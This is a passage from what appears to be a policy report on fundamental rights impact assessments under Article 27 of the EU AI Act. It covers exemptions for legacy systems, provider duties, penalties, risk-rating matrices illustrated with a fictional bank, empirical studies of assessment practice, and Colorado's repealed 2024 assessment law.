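Article 111 exempts high-risk systems from the Act's rules if they were on the market or in service before the start date of 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The article covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the exemption seems to extend to deployers' duty to carry out a FRIA.

It could also cover organisations that start using an old product later. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, the decisive date is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. Later units can still be sold without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. If the software firm had sold Eastmere's system to another bank in November 2027, Eastmere could apparently introduce it in 2028 without an assessment.

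This fits poorly with the purpose of Article 27, which is to examine how an organisation uses a system. If Eastmere stopped having officers review refusals and let the system decide alone, the risk to applicants would change greatly even if the software stayed the same.

Under Article 111, the exemption ends only if there are "significant changes" in a system's design, so a new purpose might not be enough to end it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, instead describes the trigger as a substantial modification, a term the Act defines separately and which includes some changes to a system's intended purpose.

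Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A welfare office therefore gets extra time to assess an old system, whereas a bank may never have to assess one. EDRi and ECNL both warn that the exemption for old systems encourages companies to put systems on the market before the deadline.

### What the deployer needs from the provider

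A deployer that buys an AI system can observe its own staff and customers, but it usually knows little about how the system was built and depends on the provider for that information. Three other articles set out the provider's main duties.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopts measures against them. It tests the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and considers whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The remaining risk must be acceptable. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a welfare office gives one employee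 300 flagged cases a day to check, the resulting risk belongs in the office's own assessment.

Article 13 determines what the deployer learns from this work. The provider must supply instructions that include:

- the system's intended purpose and expected accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk
- measures for human oversight
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups and what data it needs.

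Eastmere would use these instructions for point (d), on risks, and point (e), on oversight. It would also use them for its DPIA, so an error in the instructions could affect both assessments.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", which could be a serious limitation because a provider might decide that overall accuracy is enough. Amsterdam discovered its model's bias only by comparing groups, and a deployer that received one overall figure would have no reason to suspect a similar problem. The provider's technical documentation must include test reports and measurements of potentially discriminatory impacts, but it is meant for authorities and the bodies that certify products, and Article 13 does not entitle deployers to see it.

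Under Article 43, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment. For nearly all the systems that need a FRIA, the provider does this itself by checking its own quality management and technical documentation. Only biometric systems may need an outside assessment, depending on whether the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. The CE marking on a credit-scoring system therefore doesn't mean that anyone independent has tested it, and Eastmere shouldn't use it as evidence that the scores are fair.

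A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a university that uses a general-purpose chatbot to grade exams takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and the conformity assessment. The original provider must then share information and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

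### If the provider's information is thin

Article 27 contains no exception for deployers who know too little about their system. They must take the provider's information into account, and recital 96 adds that they should also consider other relevant information. A deployer that wrote only "the provider reports no risks" would be following the text very loosely.

A buyer has the best chance of getting the information it needs before it signs a contract. It can go through the list in Article 13, ask for whatever is missing, and make the purchase conditional on getting it. A large city can probably insist on this, but a small school may have to accept the standard terms. The Act offers the school little help, because the model contract terms it lets the AI Office recommend are only for contracts between providers and their suppliers.

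If the instructions prove inadequate after the purchase, the deployer can remind the provider that Article 13 requires them to be complete, correct and clear, and can report the problem to the market surveillance authority. Providers that breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it isn't.

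The deployer can also run its own tests, and the Omnibus has made this easier. To test whether its system treats an ethnic minority unfairly, Eastmere may need data on ethnicity, which EU law normally protects strictly. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone, and delete it afterwards. EDRi fears that the change will make it normal to process sensitive data. The fear is reasonable, but without such tests a deployer may have no way to discover discrimination that the provider never measured.

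The deployer should record any unanswered questions in the assessment. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score for an unknown answer shows how easily missing information can lead to a low rating. The deployer can also postpone deployment until it has the answers, though Article 27 doesn't explicitly require this.

### Penalties

Skipping the assessment is a breach of the Act, but the Act does not set a specific fine for it. Article 99 lists the breaches that can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 27. The penalty therefore seems to be left to the member states, which must each set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any breach, so a bank that skipped its assessment could face a large fine in one country and a warning in another.

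Member states also decide how far to fine their own public bodies, which must do most of the assessments, so a city that breaks the law could face no fine. The European Data Protection Supervisor, however, can fine EU institutions up to €750,000.

Public authorities that skip the assessment may still face a penalty under Article 26, which requires them to register their use of a high-risk system. The entry must normally include a summary of the FRIA's findings, so an authority that had done no assessment could not register properly and would breach Article 26 as well. This argument would not work against a bank or an insurer, because private companies acting for themselves have no such duty to register.

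It is also uncertain whether a false assessment can lead to a fine. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information "in reply to a request" carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A deployer sends its FRIA without being asked, so the fine may apply only if the authority follows up with questions.

### What the public can see

The full assessment goes to the market surveillance authority, and Article 27 does not require anyone to publish it. The public can expect to see only the summary that a public authority enters in the EU database, next to a summary of any DPIA. This is less than in Canada, where departments publish the completed questionnaire. A short summary could easily omit the answers that an outsider would want to question.

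Police, migration, asylum and border authorities, which use some of the most sensitive systems, register them in a closed section of the database and don't have to include even a summary of the FRIA's findings. Das and colleagues could read IRCC's assessment of its visa triage, despite its faults, and compare it with applicants' experiences, but researchers studying a similar system in the EU might have no assessment to read.

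These rules don't require banks and insurers to publish anything. A rejected applicant who suspects that Eastmere's system discriminates could take her case to a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Under Article 77, that body can ask the market surveillance authority for documents, and the authority must respond without undue delay. The European Parliament and Council specified in the Omnibus that such bodies also keep any existing powers to request information directly from companies. EDRi still warns that requesting documents through the authority may complicate oversight, especially of sensitive systems used by police, migration authorities and other public bodies.

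## How to rate a risk to a right: the European methods and the draft template

Article 27 requires deployers to describe the risks to people's rights but provides no scale for rating how serious they are. Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, developed one such scale. His method, which the Catalan data protection authority also uses, rates each affected right separately. The official questionnaire that deployers will have to submit is still a draft.

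### The Commission's draft questionnaire

The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the European Commission's announcement of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), which lists the six required elements. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The template must leave room for references to a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where relevant.

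Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to test it on one of their own systems and gave them until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many volunteer, the office will choose deployers of different sizes from a mix of sectors and countries. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. The Commission plans an online version.

The tests should show which questions confuse deployers, but they are less likely to show whether the answers are any good. The Dutch organisations that Blijden and colleagues studied found their assessments useful even though many of the completed forms were poor. To find poor answers, the AI Office would need someone other than the deployer to read the completed forms.

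In April 2025, Europe's national human rights institutions asked for a public consultation on the template through their network, ENNHRI (2025). They also asked for fuller guidelines, for instance on which private companies count as providing public services. The Commission has now partly met both requests. But ENNHRI wanted outside views early on, and the public is commenting on a form that the AI Office has already drafted.

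The wording of this form matters more than usual because the law requires little else. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

### Four judgements about each right

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) examines the origins of the duty to carry out this assessment and the key elements of a model template. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a note for the Commission's research department, is meant for scientists who apply to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and for the ethics experts who review their proposals.

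The note "does not constitute official EU guidance", so a bank could not present it as proof of compliance with Article 27. Researchers have a stronger reason to follow it, because reviewers who use its checklist should ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one, as Rijo reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026).

An assessor starts by working out which rights the system could affect. To help, the note gives examples from 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Medical AI that under-represents some groups of patients may affect both their right to health and their protection from discrimination. A companion robot for schoolchildren may suggest values to them, which raises questions about freedom of thought as well as education. The note also lists credit scoring as a use that can affect consumer protection, an effect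 a bank might otherwise overlook.

The assessor then makes four judgements about each affected right, on a scale of low, medium, high and very high.

| Judgement | What the assessor asks | What it contributes to |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is the harm? | Likelihood |
| Exposure | How many people could it reach? | Likelihood |
| Gravity | How bad would it be? | Severity |
| Effort | How hard would it be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects? | Severity |

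One matrix combines probability and exposure into a likelihood rating, and another combines gravity and effort into a severity rating. Likelihood and severity together give the overall rating of the risk to each right. The assessor then chooses measures against the risk and rates it again. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average the ratings of different rights.

In October 2026, the Catalan authority released a free desktop program for deployers that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo's *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026). Software can apply a matrix consistently, but the user must still supply the judgements.

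### A worked example

Eastmere, the invented bank, wants to rate the risks to two rights. Its model gives low scores to recent immigrants with a short address history, which threatens their right to non-discrimination. The right to data protection is also at risk, because employees could read applicants' files without a good reason.

The bank is considering one measure, a review in which a loan officer accepts proof that the applicant pays rent on time. Many tenants can prove this only with bank statements.

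The Catalan template has separate matrices for likelihood, severity and overall risk. For brevity, the Eastmere example uses one invented matrix for all three. The assessor finds one judgement in the left column and the other in the top row, and reads the result where they meet.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High | High |
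| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

The bank's ratings before and after the measure look like this.

| | Non-discrimination, before | Non-discrimination, after | Data protection, before | Data protection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Exposure | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Likelihood** | High | Low | Low | Low |
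| Gravity | High | High | Low | High |
| Effort | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| **Severity** | High | High | Low | High |
| **Overall** | **High** | **Medium** | **Low** | **Medium** |

Before the measure, the model lowers the scores of most people who immigrated recently. Someone who is refused a car loan may lose a job she can't reach by bus, though another bank might lend to her. After the measure, the people still at risk are mainly the few who can't prove they pay their rent. Exposure falls, but the harm to each person still affected is as grave as before.

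The measure increases the risk to data protection. A bank statement can reveal an illness, a donation to a mosque or money sent to relatives, whereas an address history reveals very little to a prying employee. The bank can't make an employee forget what they have read. More loan officers would also handle these files, which raises the probability that one of them looks without a good reason.

Suppose the bank turned the ratings into numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for very high, and averaged them. The average would be (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, or medium, before the measure and (2 + 2) / 2 = 2, also medium, afterwards. The first average hides a high risk of discrimination. A manager comparing the averages would conclude that the measure had done nothing, when it had made discrimination less likely but increased the risk to privacy.

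Adding the numbers, as Canada's questionnaire does with its points, would give 4 both times. The Australian rule, which uses the highest risk as the overall rating, does better because the result would fall from high to medium. But the manager still wouldn't learn that the risk to privacy had risen.

With separate ratings, the bank can see that data protection needs its own measure. It could ask applicants to black out everything on the statement except the rent payments. If this reduced the gravity to low, the severity would fall to medium and the overall rating would return to low.

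Averaging also has two problems in principle. The four levels only rank the risks, so the step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from high to very high. An average also treats the rights as interchangeable, although a bank's excellent data security does not help a woman who is wrongly refused a loan.

Each rating still involves some of this trading-off. In Eastmere's matrix, a low likelihood reduces a high severity to medium, and likelihood depends partly on how many people the harm could reach. The risk to immigrants without proof of rent is rated medium because there are so few of them. This is a sensible way to decide which problem to deal with first, but a poor way to judge whether the bank has respected these immigrants' rights, since each of them has the right individually.

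### Why data protection should not absorb the other rights

Mantelero shares EDRi's concern that DPIAs neglect other rights in practice. Assessors tend to justify their decisions using the categories of data protection law, which "largely obscures the rationale" concerning other rights. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*, which proposes its own four-phase framework, similarly finds that guidance on DPIAs has concentrated on data protection and is less developed on broader rights.

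A combined form can save organisations from describing the same system twice. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, starts with a shared description, followed by separate parts for data protection and fundamental rights. The data protection part takes up about 40 of the 64 pages, and the fundamental rights part takes up five. Some of this difference is to be expected, because data protection law has many specific requirements to check, while an assessor can reuse the same short set of matrices for every right. But someone filling in the form in order would reach discrimination, health and education only after dozens of pages on data. The data protection part also has a heading for "Opinion of data subjects", which has no equivalent in the rights part.

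The template does have one useful question near the start, before any rating, about whether less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results.

### When assessors disagree

*Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* notes that organisations often find rights too abstract to assess easily. Splitting the question of how bad a risk is into four makes it more manageable, but the answers still depend on the assessor's judgement.

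A small disagreement between assessors can change the result. Suppose a second assessor at Eastmere thought more immigrants would be unable to prove their rent, and rated the exposure to discrimination after the measure as medium instead of low. The likelihood would then be medium and the overall rating would be high, the same as before the measure. The second assessor would report no improvement, unlike the first, although they disagreed by only one step on the exposure scale.

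Other disagreements do not affect the rating. If the second assessor thought that finding another lender was very hard and raised the effort from medium to high, both the severity and the overall rating would stay the same. It would therefore help the bank to change each judgement by one step, see which changes alter the rating, and research those judgements further.

Eastmere could settle the dispute over exposure by asking recent applicants what proof of rent they have, or by trying the review on a few hundred files. Gravity is harder to settle because it depends on what the loan means to the person who is refused. A manager who has never needed a car loan may guess badly, which is a reason to ask immigrants themselves.

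The assessor must also decide which group to use when rating exposure. The table rates exposure to discrimination as high because the harm could reach most recent immigrants. If the group were all of Eastmere's applicants, the rating might be low, because recent immigrants might be a small share of them. The overall result before the measure would still be high here, but if the harm were less probable, the choice of group could lower it. A deployer should therefore record which group it uses, and use the same one before and after each measure.

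The ratings can still be useful, because a reader can dispute "exposure: low, because few applicants lack proof of rent" much more easily than a bare "medium". The argument for the method is therefore much weaker if the deployer records only the ratings, without the reasons.

### Some interferences are unlawful at any rating

Under Article 52 of the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate, even if the residual risk is low. A deployer could reduce the probability of a harm and compensate everyone affected, but still fail this test if a less intrusive method would have served the same purpose.

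If Eastmere refused loans because of applicants' ethnic origin, it would break discrimination law even if it did so rarely and corrected every refusal on appeal. The use of address history is less clear because it looks neutral, but it can amount to indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage and the bank has no adequate justification. The proposed measure also matters here, because if rent payments predict repayment just as well, the bank will find it harder to explain why it needs the address history.

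A lawyer should consider this legal question before anyone rates the risk, because it cannot be settled with the matrices. The Catalan template covers part of it with an opening question about whether the project uses any practice that the AI Act prohibits. The Dutch FRAIA goes further by requiring a team to justify a serious infringement or change its plans. A deployer could use the FRAIA's test to decide whether an interference is permissible, and then use Mantelero's ratings to decide which of the remaining risks to reduce first.

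### Ethics assessments and rights assessments

Research funders have long asked for ethics reviews, and the EU's traditional procedure does not focus specifically on fundamental rights. Mantelero's note therefore combines an ethics assessment with a rights assessment. The first covers whether an AI application fits the values of groups in the place of use, and the second covers whether it respects the rights and freedoms of the individuals it affects.

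The answers can differ. Suppose most people in a small town think it fair for the local bank branch to favour families who have lived there for generations. An ethics review that relied on local values might find little wrong with this. But a newcomer's right to equal treatment doesn't depend on her neighbours' approval, and she can ask a court to enforce it.

Ethical standards can also be stricter than legal ones. Hans de Zwart thought it wrong for Amsterdam to judge welfare applicants by patterns in data about past behaviour. He could hold that view even if a court found that Smart Check violated no one's rights. An assessment limited to the Charter might omit his objection or reduce it to a narrower complaint about privacy or discrimination.

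A rights assessment has the advantage that the list of rights already exists. A company can't leave out non-discrimination to emphasize innovation instead, as it could if it wrote its own ethical principles. But the company still has a lot of freedom to decide how far a right extends and how badly a system affects it.

### A guide to the whole process

A rating is of little use if the organisation has already decided to deploy the system. This is the main concern of ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist and says it "must inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact".

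The guide divides the process into five phases and includes a questionnaire, to which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively. The guide is mainly for public authorities, but organisations outside the scope of Article 27 can also use it. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* suggests doing similar assessments voluntarily for lower-risk systems.

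Mantelero's matrices and this guide largely complement each other. A city could follow the guide's phases and use the matrices to rate the risk to each right during the risk analysis. It would still have to submit the official template once that is final, so the guide's questionnaire can only supplement the template.

CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* recommends the guide to civil society groups as a benchmark for telling a serious assessment from box-ticking. To do this, a group needs to see the assessment, which the deployer doesn't have to publish. The group could ask for a copy, or offer to take part while the deployer is still writing it, but the deployer can refuse both.

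## What European developers and users of AI do in practice

Mantelero's rating method starts with a list of the rights a system could affect. European organisations that build or use high-risk AI rarely make such a list, according to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). None of the providers and deployers FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. FRA also contributed to the draft template for Article 27.

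### The Agency for Fundamental Rights study

The researchers interviewed 38 people between summer 2024 and early 2025, soon after the EU adopted the AI Act. Eleven worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both. The other 12 were experts, such as academics, civil society staff and people who used to work on the systems. The interviews covered systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, in five areas: asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. There were six to ten interviews for each area. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views in focus groups or short interviews.

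FRA promised anonymity but still had trouble finding people to interview. Those who agreed may have been more confident about their systems than those who refused, so practice elsewhere could be worse. There were few interviews in each area, so the study can show what organisations overlook but not how often. These omissions did not breach the AI Act, because its assessment duties had not yet begun to apply.

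Most organisations checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, often informally. One organisation that used AI to search for information about asylum seekers' countries of origin treated respect for the right to asylum as an "unspoken premise". A recruitment software provider held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. Another organisation measured age and gender bias in its recruitment system, which raised awareness but led to no new measures. One provider had written no internal guidelines on fundamental rights because too few customers had asked about them.

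| Area | Risks that providers and deployers raised | A right that none of them mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Bias or data protection (all six), access to a remedy (five of six) | Protection in the event of removal or extradition |
| Education | Bias (all five), privacy or data protection (four of five) | The right to education |
| Employment | Mainly bias | The freedom to choose an occupation and the right to work |
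| Law enforcement | Bias (one of three) | The presumption of innocence and the right of defence |
| Public benefits | Bias (five of eight), privacy or data protection (five of eight) | The right to social security and social assistance |

Some of these gaps are partly differences in vocabulary. Several people in education acknowledged that their software could misjudge how well a child reads, which is a risk to the child's education whether or not they call it that. One provider in public benefits mentioned that people might lose income.

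The gap in law enforcement is harder to excuse. One system estimates how likely a report of theft or burglary is to be false, so it can cast suspicion on the person who made it. The only provider interviewed in this area and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risk to fundamental rights. Experts thought the system might disadvantage tourists, immigrants and others who don't speak the language well. In a Spanish discussion of the same kind of system, one participant asked how anyone could complain about software they didn't know existed.

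Awareness also depended on how the interviewer asked. A provider of software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects said, when prompted, that it saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later conceded that the result might influence the asylum decision. An expert said that if the software gets the dialect wrong, officials will presume the applicant is lying.

### Human oversight as the usual safeguard

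Many interviewees relied on human oversight to reduce risks. One education provider thought its system posed no risk to fundamental rights because it did not replace human judgement. IRCC made much the same argument for its visa and work permit tools. Other organisations used measures such as training videos, a second person to confirm results, warnings about results that might be inaccurate, and permission for staff to ignore the system.

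In its press release, FRA called human oversight "not a blanket solution", because people may trust a system too much or fail to spot its mistakes. In most cases discussed in the interviews, it was unclear why an organisation had chosen a safeguard, or whether anyone had tested it. A deployer could test human oversight by giving staff some cases in which the system's answer is known to be wrong and counting how many they correct.

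The members of the public wanted human involvement too. A Swedish participant wanted a teacher to make the final decision about a child's reading, and a Dutch participant did not want a job interview with only a computer. These preferences are reasons to keep a person involved even where doing so does not make the results more accurate, but they are not evidence that oversight prevents errors.

### What the agency recommends

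FRA made recommendations on five subjects:

- The definition of AI: authorities should interpret it broadly, because simple statistical models can discriminate too.
- The exemption in Article 6(3), under which a provider can decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk: the Commission should interpret it narrowly, monitor its use, and delete conditions that providers abuse.
- Guidance: it should always cover privacy and data protection, equality, and access to a remedy, with examples of other rights for each area.
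- Evidence: the EU and its member states should pay for studies of risks and safeguards, especially better bias tests.
- Oversight: independent bodies should have enough money, staff and expertise to check organisations' own assessments.

The interviews support the concern about the exemption. In some cases, people who worked with the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk. The Digital Omnibus has since made the exemption harder to monitor.

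FRA also outlined a four-step assessment. An organisation describes the system, identifies the people it could affect, assesses and reduces the risks to their rights, and then decides whether the remaining interference with those rights is necessary and proportionate. The last step includes comparing the system with ways of reaching the same goal without AI.

The agency's study does not establish its claim that rights assessments lead to better-performing technology, because it did not compare the performance of systems with and without an assessment. Several interviewees expected the AI Act to improve products or drive out careless competitors, while one in public benefits feared that it would make an already cautious authority hold back.

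### Skills, staff time and cost

Privacy assessments give some idea of what happens once an assessment becomes compulsory. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries in early 2025, including 19 from Europe. Most worked in privacy roles, and many had done dozens of DPIAs or similar assessments.

Fourteen of the 26 used methods that they or their organisations had developed. Of the 24 who discussed how thorough assessments were, 11 described their own approach as detailed, and half used or had seen a lightweight version. Some of those who had seen one compared it to ticking boxes. Five complained that organisations often do the assessment as an afterthought, when the project is harder to change.

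A lack of knowledge can hinder assessments. One privacy engineer warned that someone who does not understand a project may fill in the screening form wrongly, so that the project never gets a full assessment. In other organisations, the responsible manager knows too little, so the data protection officer has to lead the work. In a Dutch pilot of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment cited by FRA, some government organisations also lacked the necessary expertise.

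The people whose data an organisation uses seldom take part in the assessment. Of the professionals Wairimu and colleagues interviewed, eleven said this rarely or never happened, and five said they did involve these people. One said clients saw no reason to involve them. Others mentioned confidentiality and the expense of consulting possibly millions of people. Surveys or focus groups with a small sample would cost much less, and some interviewees already used them.

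Good figures on staff time and cost are hard to find, partly because people use the word "assessment" for very different amounts of work. A data protection officer in Russia with about six years' experience reported roughly 1,000 assessments, which is more than three a week. A researcher in Belgium with about four years' experience reported four major assessments and 20 to 30 minor ones. An average cost per assessment would mean little unless researchers first established what each assessment involved.

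Compliance software does not necessarily save money. The professionals often mentioned OneTrust, a commercial product, but one called it expensive because companies need consultants to use it well. Another had tried several vendors' products and found that they looked good but had no value.

Some participants had begun to consider building fundamental rights assessments on top of DPIAs, or combining several assessments into one. This could save work, but there were concerns about "assessment fatigue". A Dutch adviser warned that a DPIA made part of a general business analysis can shrink to one or two performance indicators.

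### Missing information about systems and outcomes

An Italian lawyer told Wairimu and colleagues that large suppliers sometimes provide a finished assessment that customers can use in their own. A specialist in Turkey had received both very comprehensive assessments and unacceptable ones, and an American consultant thought suppliers were often vague on purpose. But suppliers may also have trouble with the questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of factsheets that suppliers complete for US public agencies, notes in its interview guide that some suppliers struggled to answer.

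An audit in Barcelona shows what a deployer can miss. The city's employment service, Barcelona Activa, uses a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. Its staff turn each vacancy into search terms, the platform returns a list of candidates, and the staff choose a shortlist. The audit, *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

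Overall, men and women did about equally well. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women were shortlisted at only 79% of the men's rate, just below the 80% that US guidelines use as a warning sign of discrimination. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the men's rate, but there were only 285 in the sample. People aged 55 and over did not appear in the records, although they made up almost 16% of the city's labour force. Their absence suggests a rule or a problem with the data more than many separate decisions by staff.

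Neither the employment service nor the auditor could find out how TalentClue matched candidates to jobs, or whether the company had tested the results for fairness. The service also lacked information it could have collected itself. It did not record the search terms, the candidates the search left out, or the reasons for each shortlist, and it did not systematically ask whom employers hired. Almost a quarter of the records had no information on gender. These gaps make it difficult to tell how much of the disparity came from the platform and how much from the staff.

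Eticas, where Galdón-Clavell works, carries out such audits, so it stands to gain if more employers accept the paper's case for continuous monitoring. The figures still support that case, because the overall gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, and an assessment from 2017 would have become badly outdated.

Like Barcelona's employment service, one public body in FRA's study learns little about outcomes. It uses AI to find security-related information in asylum interviews and sends reports to the security authorities. Its representative called the process "a one-way ticket". The organisation never hears back, so it cannot know how many innocent people the system has brought under suspicion.

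### Tools meant to make the work easier

Researchers have tested several tools for writing or presenting assessments. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) evaluates a new report template, and *Impact Assessment Card* evaluates a short summary of a finished report. *RiskRAG* (2025) describes a tool that generates risk reports about AI models, and *Privy* (2025) describes one that uses a language model to help product teams assess privacy risks.

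| Tool | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* | 8 AI practitioners and 5 compliance experts | New template or a baseline report | Participants found the new template more complete, but rated it lowest for alignment with the EU AI Act |
| *Impact Assessment Card* | 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public | Card or full report, used to write an email for or against a system | People with the card worked faster and wrote better emails |
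| *RiskRAG* | AI developers, in a preliminary study | Generated report or the risk sections of an existing model card | Developers rated the generated report higher on every measure |
| *Privy* | 24 practitioners, 12 with each version | Language model's help or a plain template | Privacy experts rated the assessments written with the model's help higher |

Of the four, only the Privy experiment had experts judge assessments that the participants had written themselves. With the language model's help, participants did better at both identifying risks and proposing measures. But the experiment was small, covered only the privacy risks of consumer product ideas, and could not show whether the predicted harms would occur. Participants with the plain template also rated it about as useful and easy to use as the others rated the version with the language model. They apparently did not feel that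 they were missing anything, so a team's satisfaction with a form is poor evidence that the form works.

The card helped people use an assessment that someone else had done. This would be valuable for a manager or city councillor who has ten minutes to read about a system. But if the assessor has forgotten a group of people, the card will leave them out too and mislead its readers.

RiskRAG used a weak baseline for its comparison. Model cards, the short documents developers publish with their models, often contain little information about evaluations or environmental effects, according to research cited in *Impact Assessment Card*. Developers may also prefer a fluent report without being able to tell whether it has missed a serious risk.

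A language model could probably help with the gap that FRA found, since it can easily suggest that a reading test might affect a child's right to education. One school-sector deployer in that study asked for an AI service that would interview assessors and evaluate their answers. But someone would still have to supply the facts about a particular school, such as whether teachers have time to check the results. Staff might also accept a convincing draft without thinking about it, which is also a weakness of human oversight.

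### What guidance and money could fix

Guidance could settle some questions fairly quickly. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), which proposes software for combining the two assessments, notes that the AI Act does not explain what a description of the deployer's process should contain or what it means for a system to affect someone. The Commission could define both. Worked examples and a list of relevant rights for each sector would also help. Long documents might not help, since one of FRA's interviewees felt that organisations were already "somewhat drowning" in guidelines.

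Money could pay for training, consultation with affected people and better records. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They blame a lack of funding and expect expertise to follow once someone pays for it. Article 27 may create demand for that expertise in Europe, but because no authority has to approve the result, many deployers may want only the cheapest acceptable form.

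Access to a supplier's information depends more on contracts and law than on the deployer's budget. Barcelona Activa could have spent more on analysts and still not learned how TalentClue ranked candidates.

### Difficulties that would remain

Predicting a system's effects is also difficult in itself. FRA attributes the limits of self-assessment partly to new technologies with few precedents. Before launch, nobody can observe how staff will use a system after a busy year, or how applicants will change their behaviour once they know about it. A pilot can reveal some of this, but Amsterdam's showed that even careful tests may not predict what happens next.

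More data will not settle disagreements about fairness. One recruitment deployer told FRA that ten bias measures could give "10 different stories", and a provider had learned that removing one kind of bias could affect another. Guidance could prescribe which bias measure to use, which would at least make results easier to compare.

Outcomes are hardest to observe for people a system rejects. Even if Barcelona Activa asked employers about the people they hired, it would know as little about the people they didn't hire as Eastmere knows about the applicants it refused. Barcelona Activa could learn a little by occasionally shortlisting people the platform had ranked low, if employers were willing to interview them.

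## Colorado: an assessment duty passed in 2024 and repealed in 2026

In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would have required many of its private employers to assess the software they use to choose job applicants. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will not require this of most private employers. National Law Review described the Colorado law as the first broad restriction by a US state on private companies' use of AI. The legislature delayed the law once and voted in May 2026 to replace it with one that does not require assessments.

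### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Insurers and banks counted as compliant if they were already subject to certain other rules on algorithms.

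Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age, disability or limited English. The impact assessment's risk analysis concerned only this kind of harm. A tenant-screening program that repeatedly confused applicants with other people of the same name could deprive them of a home without discriminating against any group, and the analysis could have left out this harm.

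The assessment had to contain:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them
- the categories of data it processed, and its outputs
- the categories of any data the deployer had used to customise it
- any metrics used to evaluate its performance and known limitations
- transparency measures, such as telling people that the system was in use
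- monitoring and safeguards after deployment.

Deployers had to include only what they reasonably knew or could find out. Developers had to give them the necessary documentation where feasible, but could withhold trade secrets. The law did not require deployers to rate the risks or consult anyone. It also did not expressly require a bias test, so an employer that had never compared its software's results for men and women could have had few metrics to report.

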